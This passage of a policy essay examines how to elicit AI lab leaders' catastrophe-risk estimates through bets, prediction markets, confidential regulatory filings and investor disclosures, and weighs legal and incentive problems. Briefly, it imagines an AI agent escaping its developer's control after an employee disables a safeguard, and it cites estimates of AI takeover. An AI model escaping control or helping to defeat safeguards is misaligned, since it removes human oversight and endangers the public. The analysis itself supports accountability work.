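As with scored forecasts, a sum that most people would find large may be too small to change a lab leader's answer. Suppose a leader agrees to a $1 million bet using the random method, with all repayments between $1 million and $2 million equally likely. If he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% but names a repayment limit that implies 10%, he misses only the bets with repayments between $1.11 million and $1.33 million. His expected loss is about $18,500, which is trivial compared with a $5 billion shareholding.

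A larger stake would help, but even $100 million is only 2% of a $5 billion holding. Bets would work better with heads of safety and board members who own few shares. Among leaders with large holdings, a bet would mostly identify those already willing to be candid.

A leader's shares are a much larger bet that the company will thrive, but keeping them reveals little about his view of extinction. If everyone dies, selling the shares would have benefited him only through what he bought and enjoyed beforehand.

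The shares could distort the market price of a contract on a disaster that people survive. Suppose a leader's $5 billion holding would fall to $3 billion if an AI system caused over $1 billion in damage, and he thinks there is a 5% chance of that. If he owns little else, and a dollar's value to him is inversely proportional to his wealth, then w is 5/3. He would pay up to about 8 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens, even though he expects it to pay 5 cents on average, because it would insure his shares.

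Insuring a tenth of the possible loss would take 200 million contracts and cost about $16 million at 8 cents each. In a small market, the leader's purchases alone could push the price that high, and the public might conclude that someone had seen alarming test results. A leader who wanted to influence public opinion could instead sell contracts to keep the price reassuringly low. Better-informed traders could profit by buying from him, but few people outside the company would know more than he does.

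### A public price as a new consensus

A leader whose trades stay private does not need to worry about how his estimate looks. But every trader sees the current price, and those with little information of their own have no reason to disagree with it, so the price can serve as a consensus.

Markets are still less prone to information cascades than spoken yes-or-no answers. Someone whose evidence suggests the price is wrong can profit by trading on it, which moves the price. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that this adjustment prevents cascades entirely in a simple market, but that herding can occur when traders are uncertain about more than the asset's value.

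A public market price might worsen herding in the estimates leaders give elsewhere. A leader who wanted to avoid attention could quote the market's figure, say 10%, to an interviewer and sound neither alarmist nor reckless. An organiser could reduce this problem by collecting sealed estimates before the market opened.

### Markets inside companies

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets that Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company ran for their own employees. Employees forecast sales, launch dates and demand for product features, among other things, according to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Such markets have few traders, weak incentives and participants who may want a particular result, as would a market at an AI lab.

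The markets still did better than the companies' own expert forecasters, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. A 25% reduction makes a typical error about 13% smaller. The biases also tended to shrink as traders gained experience and less skilled ones dropped out.

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that traders in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic. New employees were on the optimistic side of the trading, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Employees may have been in a better mood on those days, or the same good news may have raised both the share price and the prediction market prices, so this pattern doesn't show that owning shares made them optimistic. The traders' optimism does suggest that prices in an AI lab's internal market would understate the chance of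 an embarrassing safety failure.

People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike. They may have been sharing useful information or just opinions, but the small prizes evidently did not make them forecast independently. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* calls the overall record of corporate markets mixed.

Nobody asked these employees about catastrophes, and the questions they traded on resolved soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes. A lab could run a similar market on whether its next model will pass a safety test. Staff could use confidential information without trading on an outside exchange, and management would learn what they thought. But the public would learn nothing unless the company published the prices. Employees who recognised the chief executive's trades might also copy them.

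### Insiders who trade

Lab leaders are worth asking because they have confidential knowledge, but trading on it in a public market can be illegal. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbids trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. A leader who traded on unpublished test results could violate both this rule and company policy.

OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), the analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that had bet on events at OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts had staked more than $309,000 in the hours before the company unveiled its web browser. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that employees owned the accounts. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction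 markets* (2026) reported that OpenAI had recently banned such bets explicitly, but that few of the more than 100 companies it contacted had clear rules.

In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces soldier, with using advance knowledge of an American operation in Venezuela to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket. They allege that he made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* gives his trial date as 7 December.

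If insiders obey the law and don't trade, the price won't reflect the information an organiser wanted from them. The CFTC recognises this problem in its proposal, under which it would view a contract on a sensitive subject less favourably if the only people with real insight could not legally trade it.

Lab leaders and their staff could also cause the events they bet on. Suppose an employee buys a million contracts at 5 cents each, and each pays $1 if an AI agent escapes its developer's control. If he then disabled a safeguard and the agent escaped, he would receive $1 million for his $50,000. In March 2026, the CFTC's staff reminded exchanges that they must not list contracts that are easy to manipulate, according to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026). An exchange could ban lab employees from trading on such questions, but the market would lose the same information.

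### American rules in late 2026

A federal law lets the CFTC prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or crime if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency's existing rule goes further and bars exchanges from listing such contracts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that the June proposal would replace this ban with reviews of particular contracts. Each review could last 90 days, and trading could continue during it.

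The proposal could still subject many contracts on AI disasters to review. The CFTC would treat a contract as involving terrorism or war if either could cause the event being bet on, unless the contract's terms excluded that possibility. A contract on whether AI causes $1 billion in damage would therefore have to exclude terrorist and military uses of AI to avoid review on those grounds. Its price would then not reflect some of the dangers that worry lab leaders most.

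On 23 November 2026, the CFTC sent a final rule on prediction markets to the White House for review (Jarvis, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*, 2026). The final version may differ from the June proposal. The same day, the agency issued a separate rule on the data that exchanges must report. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) mentions an accompanying guidebook on information that identifies traders, so the regulator may be able to trace trades that a leader hid from the public.

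Congress may impose a stricter ban. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill to ban contracts tied to death, terrorism, assassination and war, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). The House of Representatives has until 3 January to approve it. Exchanges may also remove catastrophe markets without a ban, as Polymarket did earlier in 2026 when people on social media criticised its market on a nuclear detonation.

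The table shows how these obstacles would probably affect some possible contracts.

| Question | Could winners collect? | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone by the end of 2035? | No | The price would be zero or meaningless |
| Will an AI accident kill more than 50 people by the end of 2029? | Yes | The Senate bill would probably ban it |
| Will AI agents break into a particular bank in 2027? | Yes | A break-in is a crime, and lab staff might be able to cause one |
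| Will banks report more than 100 break-ins by AI agents in 2027? | Yes | Someone must decide which break-ins involved AI |
| Will a regulator order a lab to withdraw a model in 2027? | Yes | People who know about the investigation could trade on it |

Of the questions about harm, the fourth is the most likely to pass a CFTC review, because the agency considers contracts on overall crime rates less dangerous than contracts on particular crimes.

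Two people who bet privately don't need an exchange to list their contract, but state gambling laws may still apply. The CFTC cites a New Hampshire law that defines gambling as risking something of value on a future event outside one's control or influence. Under that definition, a lab leader who bet on whether AI will destroy the world would have a defence if he could show that he had some influence over the outcome.

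## Confidential risk estimates filed with regulators

A chief executive can report his company's test results to a government even if he can't legally trade on them. Under structured disclosure, every company would do this confidentially by answering the same questions. No government appears to collect catastrophe estimates from lab leaders this way. But some already ask AI companies for other information about catastrophic risk, and banks and insurers have given their regulators confidential risk estimates for years.

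### A sample form

A form for lab leaders might ask for the following.

| Part of the form | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Event 1 | The chance that one of its own AI systems acts outside its control for more than 24 hours before the end of 2027 |
| Event 2 | The chance that any company's AI kills more than 50 people in one incident before the end of 2029 |
| Event 3 | The chance that AI kills at least half of humanity, by any means, before the end of 2035 |
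| Assumptions | The same for everyone: no new laws, and no slowdown that companies have not already announced |
| Range | For each event, a best estimate and a range that has an 80% chance of containing next year's estimate |
| Reasons | The five pieces of evidence that mattered most, with references to internal documents |
| Signatures | The chief executive and an executive who does not run research or products, each giving their own estimates |
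| Dissent | The highest and lowest estimates among staff who reviewed the filing, with their reasons |

An outside panel should define the events to be estimated, so that no company can choose easy ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar separation, in which one group writes detailed stories of possible AI disasters and insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Its main concern is disasters that nobody has imagined yet. A form that listed only particular scenarios would miss those, so the third event leaves the cause open.

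The range needs a definition because "5 to 15%" for a single event is ambiguous. If the range is defined as a forecast of next year's estimate, the regulator can check it without waiting for a catastrophe. If a company files ten such ranges, about eight should contain the next year's figure. A company could pass this test by never changing its estimates, so the regulator would also have to ask why a year of new evidence had not changed them.

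The second signature borrows from the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can use to show they comply with EU law. One way to satisfy the code is to put a senior executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. That executive loses less from a high estimate than a head of product would, but still works for the chief executive. Separate estimates also prevent a committee from merging everyone's views into one cautious company figure.

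### How a filing differs from a survey

Leaders can ignore a survey, but a company that refuses to file breaks the law. If the regulator has the power to demand test results, emails and minutes, it can also compare them with the company's answers. False answers can carry legal penalties.

A false probability is harder to prove than a false test result, because a probability is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about investor filings, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion is an untrue statement if the speaker does not believe it, and can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Under a similar rule, a leader who filed an estimate of 3% would be in trouble if he had written 20% in an email, or if he had left out a test that alarmed his staff. But if he had never written down his real estimate, the regulator would struggle to prove that the filed one was false. Companies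 might therefore respond to inspections by keeping fewer records, much as Greenspan expected Fed officials to move their real discussions elsewhere if their meetings were open.

Punishing false statements also gives leaders a new reason to repeat their public figures. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. The ban also covers statements outside filings, but it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A leader who has said 5% in interviews and then files 30% gives the state evidence that he misled the public, so his lawyers would presumably tell him to file 5%.

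### What existing rules ask for

None of the main rules requires a numerical catastrophe estimate.

| Rule | What companies file | Who sees it | Probability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A report on each model and its risks | The EU's AI Office, while the public may get a summary | Yes, but words are enough | In use; companies choose whether to sign |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | State emergency officials who need to know | Not required | In force |
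| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours | State officials | Not required | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | No government filing among its main terms | Company boards and outside auditors | Not required | Signed in September; voluntary |

The European code comes closest to requiring confidential risk estimates. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each major risk from a model, but they may use words such as "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of numbers. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. For a company's most capable models, it normally gets an update at least every six months. It can also ask for more samples of a model's test answers and for records of the company's key decisions, which give it some way to check the company's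 claims. However, the estimates cover individual models, so a company could rate every model it sells as low-risk even if its chief executive expected the industry as a whole to cause a disaster.

The code also calls for companies to forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger they have defined. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Unlike estimates of extinction, these forecasts can be checked if a model reaches the level, so the AI Office could score them. Scoring would be easier if every company used the same levels, but the code lets each define its own.

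The companies may herd in these forecasts because the code lets them use estimates made jointly with other developers. The European Commission says that signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. At its third meeting, members considered combining companies' forecasts into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast would help a company that knew little, but it would also give companies a consensus to copy. Each company should therefore file its own forecast before it sees the others'.

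Under California's less demanding law, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The summaries could cover unreleased models, but a $1 billion cyberattack and the end of humanity both count as catastrophic, and nothing requires a company to separate them. Officials must restrict access to the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised information about safety incidents each year, but the law does not require a similar report on the risk assessments.

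SB 53 may do more to reveal disagreement inside companies. It protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general. Large companies must also let these employees raise such concerns anonymously, and must normally pass the concerns to officers and directors at least once a quarter. A leader who filed a very low estimate would know that his safety staff could contradict it.

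New York's RAISE Act overlaps with much of California's law and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois legislators have addressed the subject in SB 315. At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Auditors might produce records that a regulator could later compare with a filing, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

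### Confidential filings in finance

American bank supervisors give each bank a confidential rating, which the bank may not disclose. The rating can still become public if the bank fails. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, and seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review that disclosed the bank's ratings and supervisors' criticisms. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The review also found that when the bank's own model showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank, which lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual risk.

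Insurers file something closer to the sample form. Since the mid-2010s, large American insurers have had to assess their own risks and solvency each year and send a summary to their main state regulator. The chief risk officer or a similar executive signs it, attesting that the company uses the process it describes and that the board has received a copy. State laws protect the reports from public records requests and from subpoenas in private lawsuits. A lab leader worried about the kind of court order that Boston College faced would want the same protection. But the executive doesn't attest to a probability, and because the reports are secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are frank or boilerplate.

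Insurers also estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a question from the US government's 2024 request for data on terrorism insurance. It describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a breeze from the south-west. Each insurer must estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The government can compare the answers because every insurer is given the same event. But insurers estimate only their losses, not the likelihood of the attack. They can calculate those losses from their records of which buildings and employers they cover, while a lab leader has no comparable records from which to calculate the chance of extinction.

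Banks report probabilities, and researchers have found that banks that gain from low numbers tend to report low numbers. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks that used their own models to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. A lower estimate let a bank hold less capital against a loan. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated. In the United States, Plosser and Santos compared estimates by different banks that had lent to the same borrower in the same deal, and found that banks short of capital gave lower probabilities of default. Honest mistakes in the models could explain the German result, but they explain the American one less easily.

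A regulator could compare AI companies in the same way without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If companies about to release a model always gave lower estimates than the others for the same event, that would suggest bias. But with so few companies, it might take years to distinguish this pattern from chance. The lower estimates might also be justified, since a company might release a model because it had good evidence of safety.

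### When the regulator is the audience

A confidential filing frees a leader from worrying about how his estimate looks to the public, but it may give him a stronger motive to influence the regulator, which can restrict his company. Under the European code, a company may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Suppose that an honest estimate would delay a release and cost the company $200 million, and that a false estimate has a one in five chance of discovery. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion for lying to lose money on average. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, so $1 million is about 16 minutes of revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover for companies this large. At that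 rate of revenue, the limit would be about $978 million, slightly below the $1 billion in this example.

The motive can also push estimates up. A leader who wants the government to slow the whole industry, perhaps because his company is ahead, would give a high estimate for everyone's AI and a low one for his own. A company would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger from its rivals if it relied on a clause that let it consider going further because a competitor had released something potentially unsafe. The European taskforce discussed such clauses in July 2026, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances.

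If companies used common definitions, the regulator could detect some of this. Suppose five companies each put the chance that their own models cause a particular disaster at 1%, and the chance that the other four companies' models cause it at 12%. But those four companies' estimates for their own models add up to at most 4%. Each company therefore thinks its rivals are at least three times as dangerous as they claim to be, so some of the estimates must be wrong. The companies might all sincerely trust their own safeguards more than their rivals', but the regulator would know which estimates to question and could ask each company what it had seen at its rivals that worried it.

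Inspectors can use internal records to check the reasons behind an estimate better than the estimate itself. They can establish that a company left out a failed test, or that its head of safety objected. But if two honest people with the same evidence can say 2% and 20%, inspectors can't tell from records which figure a leader believes unless he wrote it down. Companies might also settle on safe wording. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has published an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) that draws mainly on the European code and also on SB 53. Examples like this help companies include everything the rules require, but if they all copy the same one, their documents will sound alike even when their beliefs differ.

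Separating the body that collects estimates from the one that enforces the rules would weaken the influence motive more directly. American aviation has done this since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes. California has partly separated the two roles. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the risk summaries, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. SB 53 gives neither of them the power to stop a release, so a high estimate has milder consequences for a company in California than it might in Europe.

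The organisation collecting the estimates would struggle to keep them from enforcers if they were alarming enough, for example if three chief executives said they expected a catastrophe within a year. But if the law required it to alert enforcers whenever an estimate passed 20%, leaders who believed 25% would be tempted to write 19%. NASA rarely faces this problem because pilots mostly report incidents that are already over.

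Publishing only pooled results would stop newspapers from comparing the leaders by name, but it would not hide their answers from the regulator. Outsiders might also work out individual answers by subtraction, as they could with a confidential survey. The European code's lead drafters assumed that its rules on severe risks would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to *AI Act Documents*.

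### Warnings to investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their risks in a prospectus. Lawyers draft these warnings, and in September 2026 Semafor asked, in *How do you price the end of the world?*, how the firms working for Anthropic and OpenAI would address the risk of civilisation ending. By then, OpenAI had also submitted draft documents confidentially. Such drafts are a poor place for a leader to disclose a frightening estimate, because a company must publish its filing before it sells shares.

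In late September, Reuters and other outlets saw a leaked draft of Anthropic's IPO filing that warned of "existential risks to humanity" and spent 80 of its 261 pages on risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The filing that the company published on 26 October was 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. On 18 November the Securities and Exchange Commission let the sale go ahead, and Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion.

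The published warning says that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards. It gives no probability or deadline, so a chief executive could sign it whether he thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 50%. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can, because investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important one but have little to complain about if it includes an unnecessary one.

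Much of the filing also presents disasters as a threat to the business. Anthropic warns that an accident at any AI company could damage the industry's reputation, anger the public and lead to sweeping new rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also says that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Investors need to know about these risks, but the warnings do not show how likely Anthropic's leaders think such a disaster is.

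The number of pages a company spends on risk is no better a guide to its leader's estimate of catastrophe. Musk's public estimates are close to Amodei's, but SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, spent a smaller share of its document on risk when it sold shares. Risk took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic.

Companies' risk warnings to investors can be informative. Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that the kinds of risk they described fitted their circumstances. But Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, who studied American annual reports from 1996 to 2013, found that the reports had become longer, more repetitive and less specific, with more boilerplate. In one unusually specific admission, quoted by Mint, Anthropic says in its filing that its ability to measure or forecast how fast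 its models are improving is limited, and that much of its evidence comes from indicators that lag behind events. A leader could cite the same limits to explain a wide range on the sample form.

### Whether American law can require an estimate

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Governments can usually require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients. An estimate of the probability of human extinction is closer to an opinion on a controversial subject, which courts protect people from having to state.

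The most relevant case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and required the state to publish the reports. Musk's company X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions on contested political subjects. In February 2025, California agreed not to enforce them.

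Keeping the answers secret would not fully solve the problem. A month before the *X Corp.* ruling, the same court considered another California law in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. That law made online companies assess whether their services might harm children and give the state the results on request, in confidence. The court said the First Amendment still applied despite the confidentiality, because companies had to create the reports. It ruled against the requirement mainly because the harm being assessed was that children would see disfavoured speech. But it added that requiring companies to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

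That remark supports the case for AI filings, because an AI system that breaks into a bank harms people through its actions rather than by spreading an unwelcome opinion. The parts of the sample form on tests, incidents and safeguards would probably be the easiest to defend. The estimate for 2035 would be the hardest, especially if a company argued, as Altman has, that nobody can know such a number. A government could reduce the legal risk by asking only for estimates that a company has already made, as SB 53 does with its summaries of "any assessment". But a company could then avoid filing an estimate by not making one.

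## Whether executives would agree to each design

Nobody seems to have formally proposed any of these five designs to lab leaders, and no leader appears to have accepted or refused one. The best guide to how they would respond is how they and their companies have answered similar questions, and what they would gain or lose by answering.

The nearest thing to a test was a New York City Council hearing on AI regulation on 5 October 2026, where speaker Julie Menin asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). She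 concluded that no company there could quantify the risk, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

The four representatives testified under oath, but they were policy and testing staff and could hardly give a number their chief executives had not approved. The question, as quoted in Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, also did not set a deadline or define the catastrophe, so "I don't know" was a fair reply.

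Former employees at the same hearing were more forthcoming. Coxon said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). Neither risked embarrassing a current employer. But the council presumably wanted to hear from them because they were alarmed, so the contrast does not show that current staff privately agree.

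### What happens to people who give numbers

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, declined to give a probability in August 2026. She called such estimates "just guessing" but said the risk was "not zero", according to Basir's *Can AI cause human extinction?* (2026). She said it would be irresponsible to stop talking about existential risks, and she had signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

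A month later, the reaction to Hubinger's ">10%" showed how an estimate could hurt a company weeks before a share sale. Many people called it a blunder or marketing. Inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but Axios compared its effect on outsiders to hearing Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster before take-off. Members of both parties in Congress called for new rules. Anthropic's spokesperson promised to keep testing models for dangerous capabilities, but the statement, as reported in The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, did not mention Hubinger's figure.

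Politicians have also complained to the leaders themselves. In October, White House advisers and lawmakers told reporters they wanted AI company founders to build their products quietly and safely, as the heads of other industries do. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei to object to his alarming remarks, according to NDTV's *AI कंपनियों से अमेरिका परेशान, व्हाइट हाउस ने भेजा 'साइलेंट मैसेज'*. Reassuring remarks can also draw criticism. Altman had said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the technology's benefits, and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, cited this as a reason not to trust billionaires with safety decisions.

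Amodei has moved away from giving a single figure. On CNN in September 2026, a year after his 25% estimate, he said he "used to talk in that kind of way" because it was easy, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*. He had a principled reason for the change, but Anthropic was also preparing its share sale, and the timing fits either explanation.

Some leaders have become more guarded, but not all. The Future of Life Institute found that Altman's tone had softened since 2015, when he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Musk told senators in 2023 only that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, but a year later he put it at 10 to 20%.

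Leaders may overestimate how much a frank estimate would hurt their company, since Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading despite Hubinger's post. But investors could dismiss his estimate as one employee's opinion, which would be harder if it came from the chief executive.

### The case for refusing

A leader can have honest reasons for refusing, and the best is that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, forecasters have no record of similar events to base an estimate on. The software engineer Jake Gold adds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that listeners who hear 10% from the head of an alignment team assume it is an expert estimate. Shendruk likewise complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific and so lends authority to his claim.

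This argument is stronger against a single figure such as "10%" than against a range. A leader who finds both 1% and 30% defensible can say so without claiming more precision than he has. That would still tell the public more than "not zero", which could mean anything from one in a billion to near certainty. If leaders refuse to give estimates, people who want a number will use somebody else's, which makes the existing consensus more influential.

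Amodei objects that a single probability makes the outcome sound like a matter of chance, when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do. He told CNN that the danger was very low if they took the right path and could be higher than 10% if they took the wrong one. Suppose he put the risk at 2% with a coordinated slowdown and 30% without one. His overall estimate could then be anywhere from 2% to 30%, depending on how likely he thought the slowdown was. A questionnaire that asked only for the two conditional estimates would meet his objection. He might still refuse to answer, since he gave CNN no exact figure for either path.

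Dwyer's argument that the percentage doesn't matter is weaker. If a delay removed a tenth of the risk, it would lower it by 2 percentage points when the risk was 20% but by only 0.1 points when it was 1%. Companies face such choices. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, which he called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company needs some idea of how large the danger is to decide whether a delay like that is worth it. Dwyer also said that OpenAI should train only models for which it could make an "extremely strong case" that people can control them, but someone would still have to decide how strong that case must be.

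### What the companies have accepted

AI companies have been more willing to give outsiders access than numerical estimates. In September 2026 Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, similar to an employee's. In his interview with CBS News, he compared them to food inspectors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, the evaluators would assess safety procedures, investigate incidents and examine whether models pursue their intended goals. Altman promised the same for OpenAI within a day. By November OpenAI had made arrangements that Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators".

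These evaluators may see far more confidential material than a survey would require. They could learn which tests alarmed a company's researchers without learning what its chief executive concluded from them.

Both companies have also asked for regulation. According to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* in The Business Times, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported a California law on independent AI auditors, which the state enacted on 9 September. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to require developers to assess their models' risks and to give the government power to halt development of models too powerful to contain.

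Some companies, though not all, have returned the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for its index of company safety. The questionnaire asks about practices such as outside testing and whistleblower protection.

A company can admit evaluators, support an audit law or endorse the lab employees' letter about pacing AI development without its chief executive disclosing a probability of catastrophe. Leaders who have volunteered numbers did so mostly in interviews, where they could choose which event to talk about and leave out the deadline. All five designs would set both the event and the deadline for them.

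### Records that others could demand

Before a leader answered, their lawyers would want to know who could obtain the answer later. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some private diary entries by Greg Brockman, the company's president. Victims of an accident who obtained a leader's estimate could use it to seek punitive damages, which courts can award against a company that knowingly disregards a danger. Zvi also mentions lawsuits that aim to make AI companies stop, and the plaintiffs would presumably want these estimates too.

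A company can usually keep its communications with its own lawyers out of court. A leader might therefore ask a lawyer to commission the estimate, but sending it to a survey organiser would generally end that protection.

Investigators can compel companies to disclose information. The Senate began investigating OpenAI in September after the attack on Hugging Face, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Senate committees can subpoena documents, and the exemptions in federal records law that keep a filing from the public do not apply to Congress. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to answer questions in writing. It sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about companion chatbots in September 2025. It could also ask whether a company's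 reassurances about safety matched what its leaders believed.

A share sale makes it riskier for an executive to give an estimate. American law limits what a company can say outside its prospectus while it prepares to sell shares. In 2004 Google added an interview with its founders to its prospectus after *Playboy* published it shortly before the sale. If Altman gave a new extinction estimate just before OpenAI listed, its lawyers would have to consider adding it to the prospectus. Once a company is listed, shareholders can also sue if its leader's public statements misled them about what he privately believed.

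The designs create different records.

- A confidential survey leaves a file with names in it, and even an anonymous one may leave a draft in a leader's email.
- Sealed estimates create the most damaging record, because each leader signs a dated page of reasons. Lawyers could compare that page with what his company did next.
- Scored forecasts become public anyway. A leader who forecast a 40% chance of a security failure would have to explain what he did to prevent it.
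- A bet leaves a contract or an exchange's trading records.
- A confidential filing leaves a record with the government, which a law can protect from private lawsuits.

Competition law should not be a major obstacle. It restricts rivals from exchanging information that helps them coordinate prices or production, and a bare probability of extinction reveals little about either. Executives who explain their estimates might disclose more, such as the date of a training run or a plan to delay a model. Amodei has already proposed that companies cooperate on pace, and an agreement to slow down would carry much more legal risk than a survey.

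Health-care guidance that American regulators withdrew in 2023 shows how an organiser could reduce the danger. Under it, regulators normally did not challenge surveys of hospitals' prices and costs if an outsider ran them and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to combine figures from at least five hospitals or other providers, with none supplying more than a quarter of it, and readers had to be unable to identify any provider's figures. A mean of six equally weighted estimates would include enough contributors, but it might still let outsiders identify individual estimates, because they could subtract those that two leaders had already made public. Regulators never applied the guidance to AI, but an organiser who followed it would still have a good argument that the survey was harmless.

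### Who would stay out

If some leaders refuse, the remaining answers may be misleading. In the earlier example, six chief executives had estimates of 2%, 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 25%, with a mean of 12%. If the two most worried stayed out for fear of investors, the mean of the other four would be 6.75%. If the two least worried stayed out because they thought the question silly, the mean would be 16.25%. The public would see four answers in either case and could not tell which had happened.

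If some leaders refuse to answer, an organiser can at least publish the range in which the mean for the whole group could fall. If four leaders average 12% and two refuse, the mean for all six could be anywhere from 8%, if both would have said zero, to 41%, if both would have said 100%. Even if both missing estimates were in a more realistic range of 1% to 50%, the mean could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%.

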